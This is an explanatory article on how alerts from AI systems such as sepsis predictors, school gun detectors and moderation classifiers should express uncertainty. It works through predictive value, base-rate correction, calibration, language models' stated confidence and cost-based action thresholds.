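# How AI alerts should convey uncertainty to the people who act on them

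## What an AI alert is and who acts on it

An AI alert is a message, triggered by an AI system's output, that prompts a person to look at something or to act. Hospitals use such alerts to find patients who may be getting worse, schools to spot guns on camera footage, and online platforms to find posts that may break their rules. A daughter may get one on her phone when a sensor in her father's flat detects a possible fall. The receiver is the person who acts on the alert without seeing how the system produced it. Often a reviewer checks the alert before the receiver acts on it.

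In most of these systems, a model takes in data about a case (a video frame, a patient's record, a comment) and gives the case a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert. A score of 37 out of 100 may not mean a 37% chance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied a product that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four US health systems that had each tuned it on their own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed a threshold of 37.

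### Three chains from flag to action

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches images from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), company staff review each flag that passes the threshold before it goes to the school's security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the software covers about 9,500 cameras. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that alerts there go to principals and safety assistants in the building and to the school system's central security office. Trained staff then either cancel the alert or validate it, which means notifying the police.

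Few of the software's flags reach the end of this chain. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the company's monitoring stage removed 96% of flags. Of the alerts that went to the county's schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same flags, 10,000 flags would lead to about 400 alerts to schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes. Anyone who quotes a success rate for such a system therefore has to say what counts as a success, and at which stage.

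A police officer responding to an alert may have a still image or only a dispatcher's sentence. The officer cannot tell what in the image triggered the alert or how often similar alerts have been correct, and may not know whether anyone has reviewed it since. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the officers who handcuffed four students at Kenwood High School in October 2025 had not seen that the alert had already been cancelled. The officer has minutes to decide and cannot ask the software questions. On arrival, though, the officer can see what a fixed camera could not, such as the object from another side or what the people nearby are doing.

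There is a better record of what recipients thought in the hospital case. Every hour, Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours and assigns the patient a coloured card. A rapid response nurse, working remotely, reads the charts of patients with a red card (high risk) or a black one (sepsis criteria already met) and telephones the emergency doctor. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that Duke chose these nurses because earlier projects had suggested that frontline staff, worn out by alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more.

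Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019. Neither group felt able to judge whether the model was sound. When doctors asked why a patient who did not look septic had come up as high risk, the nurses could not answer because the tool gave no reasons. "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way," one nurse said. Nurses also trusted the model more than doctors did, perhaps partly because the project team had given the nurses data on the programme's success, while several doctors were still asking for such feedback. Doctors were also short of time. A call might come in the middle of a resuscitation, and one doctor described every call as an interruption, which was even less welcome when it brought no new information.

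The doctors had information that the model lacked. They could see the patient, while the nurse, as one doctor put it, was looking at a computer screen. One doctor had noticed that every order for blood cultures seemed to bring a Sepsis Watch call about an hour later. The order meant that the doctor mildly suspected infection, but not enough to justify the full sepsis treatment. If the doctor was right about the pattern, the alert largely reflected the doctor's own suspicion, and treating it as a second opinion would have been a mistake.

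Those interviews are old by the standards of AI, and sepsis models are now more widely used. By August 2025, the product that Wong and colleagues studied was running in 731 US hospitals, according to its maker. There has been less progress on deciding who should get the alerts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of the field, found that studies are inconsistent about whether alerts should go to nurses, doctors or response teams, and about what threshold should prompt escalation.

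Content moderation often has the shortest path from alert to action. A classifier scores a post, and a moderator decides whether it stays up. In *MoMoE* (2025), a research proposal, several specialised classifiers vote on a comment, and the moderator sees a single line with a recommendation (remove, keep or review), a brief reason, and whether the classifiers mostly agreed. In one example, the line recommends review for hate speech, with low consensus, but the fuller record underneath gives the decision as "remove", with a confidence of 0.58. GPT-4o, a general language model, writes the explanation, so the moderator reads one model's account of other models' output. *Detecting Malicious Concepts without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (2025) proposes a simpler display for a different kind of upload, with colour-coded risk levels and the high-risk items first in the queue.

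A colour or a one-line reason doesn't show the moderator how accurate the classifier has been on similar posts, and a long queue leaves little time to find out. But the moderator may understand the community, and satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language all need human judgment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be high on exactly the posts that people disagree about. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to its moderators would then decide many contested cases without them. The paper measured disagreement among the raters of one public set of comments, and other communities may well disagree about different things.

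### Four outcomes and the terms that describe them

In any setting, each case ends in one of four ways. The table gives counts for a sepsis model that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The counts are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
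|---|---|---|
| Alert | True alert: 650 | False alert: 3,830 |
| No alert | Miss: 400 | Correct silence: 27,070 |

Misses are the hardest of the four to notice because the system sends no alert. In January 2025, a student at a Nashville high school shot and killed another student and himself, and the school's Omnilert system did not detect the gun. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that district officials attributed the miss to the location of the cameras.

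The terms that recur in work on alerts are ways of reading this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags. Here it is 650 out of 1,049, or 62%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves unflagged: 27,070 out of roughly 30,900, or 87.6%.
- The base rate is how common the real event is among all the cases the system watches. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of these stays, about one in thirty.
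- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Of about 4,480 flagged stays, 650 involved sepsis, which is 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one.

A nurse who receives an alert needs to know its positive predictive value, the probability that the alert is right. Vendors are more likely to quote sensitivity and specificity, and it is easy to mistake "62% sensitivity" for "62% likely to be right", which in this case would overstate the probability by a factor of four. Positive predictive value also varies between hospitals. With sensitivity fixed at 60%, Wong and colleagues found values from 13% at one health system to 26% at another.

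An AI system is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events are real. If it marks a hundred alerts "30%", about thirty of them will be real. Calibration alone doesn't ensure that the probabilities help a moderator choose which post to open first. A system that marked every alert "30%" and was right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no help with that choice. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a similar problem with one model, Laya. Its confidence was a poor guide to which decisions were most likely to be correct, even on a test where it was competitive on the Brier score, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities fall from what actually happened. The confidence of another model, Jev, was useful for picking out those decisions.

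Compliance means acting when an alert comes, as when a Duke nurse sees a red card and opens the chart. Reliance means taking no precautions when no alert comes, as when the same nurse doesn't check a patient with a yellow, low-risk card. In principle, false alerts should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. But Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that people may also stop relying on the absence of alerts when too many of a system's alerts are false.

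### How likely, and how well known

Suppose two alerts each come with a 70% chance of being right. The first estimate is based on 10,000 similar alerts, of which 7,000 proved correct, and the second on ten, of which seven did. With the usual margin of error, the true rate is between 69% and 71% for the first and anywhere from about 40% to 90% for the second. The 70% expresses uncertainty about whether this particular alert is right, and the width of the range expresses uncertainty about the 70% itself.

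Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* gives an example of each, from a model that uses blood markers to estimate whether a person is sensitised to allergens. For people with one common pattern of markers, the model gives a probability of 44%. Data from more people with this pattern would not push the probability towards zero or one, because the group includes both sensitised and unsensitised people. Another pattern occurred in only 36 participants, so the estimate itself is unreliable, and more cases would improve it.

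Most prediction tools report only the single number. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that medical models should also report the range. In their hypothetical example, one tool estimates that a 54-year-old with a brain injury has a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 48% to 69%. Every value in that range is a high risk, so the doctor can use the estimate. If the range were 8% to 89%, it would be doubtful whether the estimate should guide a decision. Ranges tend to be wider for people with rare characteristics, because the data used to develop the model included few people like them.

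Accounting for the range of risks that the data allow can change the best estimate. In another of their examples, a patient wants a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer is 5% or more. The fitted model gives 5.1%, which favors a biopsy, but averaging over the range gives 4.7%, which does not. The difference will matter only for patients close to their threshold, but many alerts are about cases close to a threshold.

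The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses from the receiver. A well-founded estimate of 40% is a reason to go and see the patient, because the record can't refine the estimate any further. If the 40% is based on only a handful of cases, the receiver should give more weight to their own knowledge of the situation and to any further information they can get in time.

### Ignoring good alerts and obeying bad ones

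Receivers can make two opposite mistakes. Alert fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response after many alerts, especially false ones. Over-trust, or automation bias, is giving an alert more weight than its record justifies. Sandhu and colleagues heard about both in interviews at Duke. Doctors said they were more likely to ignore the automatic pop-ups in the hospital's record system than a nurse's call. Another worry in the interviews was that a nurse unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too heavily on the model.

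The sepsis table shows why dismissing every alert and obeying every alert are both understandable habits, but neither works as a policy. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be correct about six times out of seven, but would miss all 650 septic patients the model had found. A doctor who obeyed every alert would reach those 650, but would also start sepsis care on about 3,830 patients who did not have sepsis.

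Many of the obvious remedies affect both failures. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts and the fatigue they cause, but it adds misses, which do the most harm where staff have come to assume that no alert means no problem. Telling staff to take every alert seriously also strengthens their response to false ones. Telling them that most alerts are wrong protects against over-trust but gives them a reason to skip the next one, which may be real. A reviewer can remove many false alerts before anyone else sees them, but this takes time. Some Duke nurses waited for more information to come into the record before calling about high-risk patients, which used up part of the early warning the model was meant to provide.

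All of these remedies except the reviewer affect true and false alerts alike. To reduce both failures together, the receiver must be able to respond more strongly to some alerts than to others, and have good reason to do so. Sandhu and colleagues accordingly argue for the right amount of trust, including some scepticism, rather than as much trust as possible. They also found that doctors had options besides obeying or ignoring an alert. Those who did not believe an alert still reported watching the patient more closely afterwards or ordering tests sooner.

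## Work out how likely an alert is to be right

A receiver can respond more strongly to the better alerts only if someone has worked out which ones they are. The place to start is positive predictive value, which follows from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The formula divides the share of all cases that are true alerts by the share that are alerts, true or false.

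Suppose a system checks 10,000 cases a day, of which ten are real, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. On an average day it flags 9.5 of the ten real cases and about 200 (2%) of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of these roughly 209 alerts, about 4.5%, or one in 22, are right.

The base rate matters more than sensitivity or specificity. Harmless cases outnumber real ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, bringing the chance that an alert is right to only 4.8%. Raising specificity from 98% to 99% would nearly double that chance, to 8.7%.

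| Real cases | Alerts per 10,000 cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,130 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 293 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 209 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 201 | 0.5% |

A vendor could run an honest trial in which one case in ten is real and report that 84% of alerts were right. At a site where one case in 1,000 is real, only 4.5% of the same software's alerts would be right. Staff could not work out that percentage from the number of alerts they get, because the daily number of alerts falls by only eight between the last two rows, while real events become ten times rarer.

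All three inputs must use the same unit, such as images or visitors. Suppose a vendor measures specificity per image, and a camera takes fifty images of each visitor. With a specificity of 98%, a harmless visitor would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alert if errors in different images were independent. The software tends to misread the same umbrella in image after image, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still well above the 2% rate for a single image.

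A site that has followed up its past alerts can skip the formula and count how many were right. The formula is for sites without such a record, and for predicting how a change in the base rate or the threshold would affect the share of alerts that are right.

### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose a reviewer checks all 209 alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. The receiver then gets about 8.5 true alerts and four false ones each day, so 68% of the 12.5 alerts are right. The reviewer removes 94% of the alerts, close to the 96% that Maryland's inspector general found were removed at Omnilert's monitoring stage. Because the reviewer also rejects some true alerts, the number of real cases missed every two days rises from one to about three.

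This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's. But the harmless images that the system mistakes for a gun are likely to be the difficult ones, so a reviewer who passes 2% of ordinary harmless images might pass 20% of these. About 40 false alerts a day would then get through, and only 18% of the alerts reaching the receiver would be right. Measuring the reviewer's accuracy on cases that the system has flagged avoids this mistake.

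Assuming independence is even less safe if the reviewer is another AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar tendency in newer models, after giving leading models from six companies 41 questions about a set of financial documents. The models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation fell to 0.21 under a revised grading scheme, so its size is uncertain.

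### Why a score of 90% can mean 0.9%

Positive predictive value is an average over all alerts. A case with a very high score should be more likely to be real than one that only just passed the threshold. Showing the receiver the score could convey this difference, but a score of 90%, the figure in the Kenwood lawsuit, may be far from a 90% chance that the case is real. Some scores were never probabilities. Others were accurate probabilities in the developer's data but are not at the site, because real events are rarer there. Developers often use data with a much higher proportion of real events than occurs in practice, since a model learns little from ten examples in 10,000.

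Suppose a developer calibrated a system on data in which half the cases were real. Among cases that scored 90%, nine were real for every harmless one. At a site where one case in 1,000 is real, a case with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being real. The correction for this lower rate uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

1. Turn the score into odds: 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.
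2. Divide by the odds of a real case in the developer's data. Half the cases were real, so those odds are 1, and the result is still 9. This number is the likelihood ratio. It means that the score is nine times as common among real cases as among harmless ones.
3. Multiply by the odds of a real case at the site: 9 × (1 ÷ 999) = 0.009.
4. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.009 ÷ 1.009 = 0.0089, or about 0.9%.

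Counting cases gives the same answer. If 45% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones get this score, then a day with ten real cases and 9,990 harmless ones produces 4.5 real cases with the score and about 500 harmless ones. In the running example, an alert is 47.5 times as common among real cases as among harmless ones (95% ÷ 2%), which raises the chance that a case is real from 0.1% to 4.5%. The reviewer's approval is 45 times as common among true alerts as among false ones (90% ÷ 2%), which raises the chance to 68%.

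*ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool with this correction built in. It predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics before the laboratory culture is ready, and a hospital can enter its own rate of resistance. The tool uses the logarithm of the odds, or logit, so that it can add and subtract where the steps above multiply and divide:

logit(local probability) = logit(model's probability) − logit(base rate in training) + logit(local base rate)

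The correction can also raise a probability. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate, which may underestimate risk at one with a 20% rate. The four steps convert a patient's 30% risk at the first hospital to 49% at the second.

This calculation assumes that the two places differ only in how common real events are, which statisticians call label shift. Real cases must look the same in both places, and so must harmless ones. The assumption would fail for a gun detector if its harmless training images showed mostly empty corridors but the school's corridors were full of phones and umbrellas. Harmless cases would then get high scores more often than they did in the developer's data, and even the 0.9% estimate would be too high.

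*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes a partial check. Under label shift, a randomly chosen real case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one as often as before. This proportion is called the AUC. If the AUC has changed at the new site, more than the base rate has changed, and the correction alone is not enough. An unchanged AUC supports the assumption of label shift but does not prove it.

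### Measuring and repairing calibration

The base-rate correction needs a score that was an accurate probability in at least one setting. To check this, an analyst takes cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training and groups them by stated probability. A reliability diagram plots each group's average stated probability against the share of its cases that were real. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the system is overconfident. For example, only 60% of the cases it scores at 80% might be real.

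Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual rate, with larger groups counting for more. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) warns that the result depends on choices such as how the analyst divides the groups.

A worse problem for alerts is that most of the cases in the average never become alerts. Suppose the system in the running example attached "90%" to all 209 of its daily alerts, of which 4.5% are right, and gave accurate probabilities to the other 9,791 cases. Its expected calibration error would be only 0.018, which looks excellent, although every probability a receiver saw would be 20 times too high. A buyer should therefore ask for the calibration of cases above the alert threshold.

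The usual fix is to leave the model unchanged and use a further set of cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts its scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses a version in which the new logit is A times the old logit plus B. An A below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and B moves all scores up or down. With A fixed at 1, Platt scaling has the same form as the base-rate correction. Isotonic regression lets the curve take any shape, as long as a higher score never gets a lower probability. This flexibility helps when the errors follow an odd pattern, but with few cases the curve may fit chance variation.

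*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression. Expected calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.039 with Platt scaling and to 0.032 with isotonic regression. But the error in the worst group rose from 0.36 to 0.46 with Platt scaling and to 0.48 with isotonic regression. Calibration can improve on average while getting worse for a range of scores, and if that range lies above the threshold, receivers will see the worse numbers. Berta and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments and dozens of methods, and found that smooth curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins.

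Neither repair makes a system better at telling real cases from harmless ones, because neither puts a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one. An analyst also has to test the repaired probabilities on cases that weren't used to choose the repair. *ARMD-Predict* used the same test data to choose its repair and to test it, and acknowledges that this makes its calibration figures optimistic.

### When the place, the camera or the population changes

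A calibration curve records how scores matched outcomes in one setting. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested what happens when the setting changes. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 image models to recognise types of white blood cell in images from one source, then tried the classifiers on images from three other sources. Expected calibration error was 0.004 on the original source but averaged 0.35 on the others, where the classifiers were often confident and wrong.

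Fixes that a developer could make in advance hardly helped. Sharma and Tapadiva tried temperature scaling, a relative of Platt scaling that adjusts a single number, the temperature. When they fitted it on the original images, the error on the new ones fell only from 0.35 to 0.32. A standard correction for label shift lowered accuracy in all 18 of their test scenarios, because the images themselves had changed as well as the proportions of cell types. The error fell to 0.07 when they fitted the temperature on labelled images from the new source, but this requires someone at the new site to label them.

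A developer's tests may not even show which calibration method to use. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods on medical images from the original setting, and again on images from elsewhere. For photographs of the retina, where cameras and clinics vary, the two rankings had little or no relation for most models. For some models, methods that ranked higher in one setting tended to rank lower in the other.

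Calibration can also get worse at a site that has changed nothing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. Both the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the measurements in the record had changed. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the drift. To keep stated probabilities accurate, a site has to keep recording what happens after its alerts and refit the curve when the probabilities no longer match the outcomes.

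### Language models' stated confidence

If a language model raises the alerts, the easiest way to get a probability is to ask it for one, but the number it gives needs checking like any other score.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The size and direction of the gap depended on how hard the question was. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance of being within a certain number of years. For the hardest version, within one year, they stated 34% on average when the true chance was 10%. For the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. If the same is true of alerts, confidence will be most inflated on ambiguous cases, where the receiver most needs it to be accurate.

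Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the most recent, so neither a model's release date nor its brand is a reliable guide to its calibration.

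Sánchez found a similar spread in September 2026. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was typically about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents. When it had to search the full set, the answers it gave had an average confidence of 94% and were right 89% of the time. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gaps may be smaller.

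The largest gap comes from a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average stated chance was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
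|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine open problems, but its stated probabilities were badly wrong. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. Still, it succeeded more often when it was more confident. It solved 24% of the problems where it stated at least 75% confidence, and 7% of the rest. A moderator with a long queue could use such confidence scores to decide what to open first, but should not assume that an alert marked "80%" has an 80% chance of being right.

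Part of the overconfidence may come from how the problems were selected. The model chose the problems it rated highly, so any problem it had overrated was more likely to be included. An alert threshold selects cases the same way, so a score that is roughly right across all cases may still be too high among those that become alerts.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it is right than the confidence it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a small model that forecasts events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. The probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the stated confidence did, with about half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). Building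 a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack. They can still treat the stated confidence as a raw score, fit a curve to it using their own past cases, and correct for the base rate.

### Estimates from a short record

The wide range given earlier for seven correct alerts out of ten comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method that works tolerably well with small numbers. Its limits are:

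[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.7), n is the number of alerts (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 40% to 89%. This record fits the 68% from the running example well, but it also fits a system that is wrong more often than right.

Published results deserve the same check. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that was slightly underconfident overall. The paper reports a breakdown in one condition, in which signs of Alzheimer's-type disease competed with signs of depression. The model's average confidence in that condition was 73%, but it was right in only four of nine trials. The Wilson interval for that result is 19% to 73%, so chance could just about explain the apparent breakdown. The result is a good reason to test ambiguous cases separately, but it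 is weak evidence of how far off the model is on them.

A site needs about 320 alerts with known outcomes to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 70%. The site in the running example reviews 12.5 alerts a day, so it would reach that number in under four weeks. A school that gets one alert a month would need 27 years, so it has to use evidence from other schools, even though their cameras and corridors differ from its own. The interval also relies on the alerts being separate events. Ten alerts about the same patient or the same umbrella stand provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

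Some uncertainty labels ignore how many past alerts a probability is based on. In a simulation with computer security alerts, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) labels an alert "high uncertainty" when its calibrated probability is between 45% and 55%. This rule would label a 50% probability based on 10,000 past alerts but not a 70% probability based on ten.

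### When the receiver has information of their own

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead a recipient who also has their own view of the case. The invented figures below describe 200 patients whose doctors received an alert giving either a 30% or a 50% chance of sepsis.

| | Alert states 30% | Alert states 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor already suspected sepsis | 14 of 20 septic (70%) | 48 of 80 septic (60%) |
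| Doctor did not suspect sepsis | 16 of 80 septic (20%) | 2 of 20 septic (10%) |
| All patients | 30 of 100 septic (30%) | 50 of 100 septic (50%) |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration. But whether or not the doctor already suspected sepsis, patients with a 50% alert have a lower risk than those with a 30% alert. The 50% alerts are right more often overall only because most of them concern patients the doctor was already worried about. If treatment is worthwhile above a 15% risk, a doctor who did not suspect sepsis should treat after a 30% alert but not after a 50% one. Hardly anyone would discover that rule or find it easy to believe.

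Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, in some cases, no one who gives more weight to higher calibrated scores can make the best decisions, even if their own confidence is a sound guide to the risk. This is because calibration holds on average over everyone who receives the scores, but each person knows different things. The Duke doctor who noticed that Sepsis Watch calls seemed to follow orders for blood cultures had spotted one way in which a score and a doctor's suspicion can be linked.

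Their remedy is to calibrate separately for each level of the receiver's own confidence. In the table, the system would show the unsuspecting doctor 20% and 10% instead of 30% and 50%. This ensures what they call human alignment, which means that the event is at least as likely when the person's confidence and the system's are both higher. The designer has to find out how confident the receiver was before the alert arrived, either by asking a quick question or by checking the record for a sign such as a test order.

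*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested, with 703 people, whether an AI's confidence is more useful when it fits with what people have seen themselves. Participants saw some of the cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. In three groups the AI was equally well calibrated, but its numbers fitted with what participants had seen to different degrees. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better colour more often, by at least 15 percentage points. However, these groups also saw different selections of cards. When the researchers kept the selection the same and realigned only the AI's numbers, the gain was about two percentage points. The second comparison is closer to what a designer can do, and it suggests a small benefit,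 at least in a card game.

Other receivers have no private information but differ in how much a mistake harms them, and the designer may not know how much. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good Brier score does not guarantee that forecasts serve all of these receivers well. In its example, half of all events are real, and a forecaster who states only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. For a receiver harmed nine times as much by a miss as by a needless response, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%. This receiver would gain 0.4 units per event on the paper's scale by responding every time, but only 0.3 by trusting the forecasts, because one in five of the "0%" events is real.

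Calibration would prevent this loss. If the same forecaster were calibrated, it would state 80% and 20%, and the receiver would respond to both. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the receiver loses from each kind of mistake, acting on well-calibrated forecasts is never much worse than acting on the base rate alone. This guarantee is modest, because a forecaster who always states the base rate also meets it. It also covers only receivers who act on the forecast alone.

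They also show that receivers don't need exact calibration. Tiny changes to the stated numbers can greatly worsen the formal measure of calibration while hardly affecting anyone's decisions. For instance, rounding 68% to 70% matters only to a receiver whose threshold for acting lies between the two.

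## Decide which actions the alert should support

Whether a 4.5% chance justifies acting depends on what the receiver could do. Looking at a live camera takes a minute and harms no one. Sending armed officers to a school can put innocent students in handcuffs, as the Kenwood lawsuit alleges. Before writing an alert, the designer needs to list the receiver's possible actions and work out how probable the event must be to justify each one.

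### The cost-loss rule

An action beats doing nothing when the probability is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of needless action ÷ (cost of needless action + benefit of needed action)

At the threshold, the expected cost of acting needlessly equals the expected benefit of acting when it matters.

Suppose staff in the running example can do nothing, check quietly by looking at the live camera or walking past, or send an armed response. A quiet check does 1 unit of harm if the alert is false and brings 50 units of benefit if it is true. An armed response does 50 units of harm if the alert is false and brings 100 units of benefit if it is true. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. The check is better than doing nothing when the probability that the alert is true is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

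The armed response must also have a better expected outcome than a check. Its outcome is 49 points worse than a check's if the alert is false and 50 points better if it is true, so its threshold is 49 ÷ (49 + 50), or about 49.5%. If nobody could check, the only alternative would be doing nothing, and the threshold would fall to 33%. If an alert has a 40% chance of being true, a school should therefore send for armed police only if no one can check first.

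The table gives the average gain per alert compared with doing nothing. The first row applies to alerts that an independent reviewer has rejected, and the 18% comes from the reviewer who tends to be fooled by the same images as the system.

| Alert | Chance it is right | Quiet check | Armed response | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejected it | 0.5% | −0.7 | −49 | Nothing |
| No review yet | 4.5% | 1.3 | −43 | Check |
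| Passed by a reviewer with similar errors | 18% | 8.2 | −23 | Check |
| Passed by an independent reviewer | 68% | 33.7 | 52 | Armed response |

Nobody knows these costs exactly, so it helps to check how far off they could be before the best action changes. The 68% alert supports an armed response until a needless one costs more than about 107, twice the assumed figure. The 4.5% alert supports a check until a needless check costs more than about 2.4. This second margin is smaller than it looks, because 200 needless checks a day take staff away from other work.

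The probability may be wrong too. If seven of ten past alerts were correct, its range is 40% to 89%. That includes the 49.5% threshold for sending armed police, so a longer record could change that decision. The whole range is far above the 2% threshold for a check, so ten past alerts are enough to justify one.

### Why one yes-or-no alert cannot suit everyone

Meteorologists have studied this rule since the 1920s. In their version, a user who can pay a cost C to protect against a loss L should do so when the probability of bad weather is above C ÷ L. This is the same rule, because needless protection wastes C and needed protection saves L minus C. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collected real ratios, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for drying raisins. A road manager should therefore act when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, and a raisin grower when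 the chance of damaging weather exceeds 3%.

A yes-or-no forecast cannot serve both of them. Richardson measured how much a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth to different users, on a scale from zero, for knowing only how often it rains, to 100%, for a perfect forecast. The forecast was worth up to 40% to users with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing to those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6.

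Probability forecasts were worth more to every user. They came from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions, so part of the gain came from better information and would have existed in any format. But Richardson also converted the probabilities to yes-or-no forecasts, using one threshold for everybody. Each threshold suited some users, while others lost much of the benefit.

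*Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, reported a similar result. The ensemble was worth more to most users one day ahead, and to all of them from three days ahead. A decade after Richardson's analysis, Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) found that a newer, high-resolution yes-or-no forecast still had no value for users with very high or very low ratios.

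Palmer and Richardson also describe a result that Allan Murphy proved in 1966. If users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast's average value to them equals its Brier skill score, which measures how far its Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the base rate. But real ratios seem to cluster at the low end. The same is probably true of alerts that call for a check that takes little effort, so a vendor's good overall score is weak evidence that the system will help the people who do the checking.

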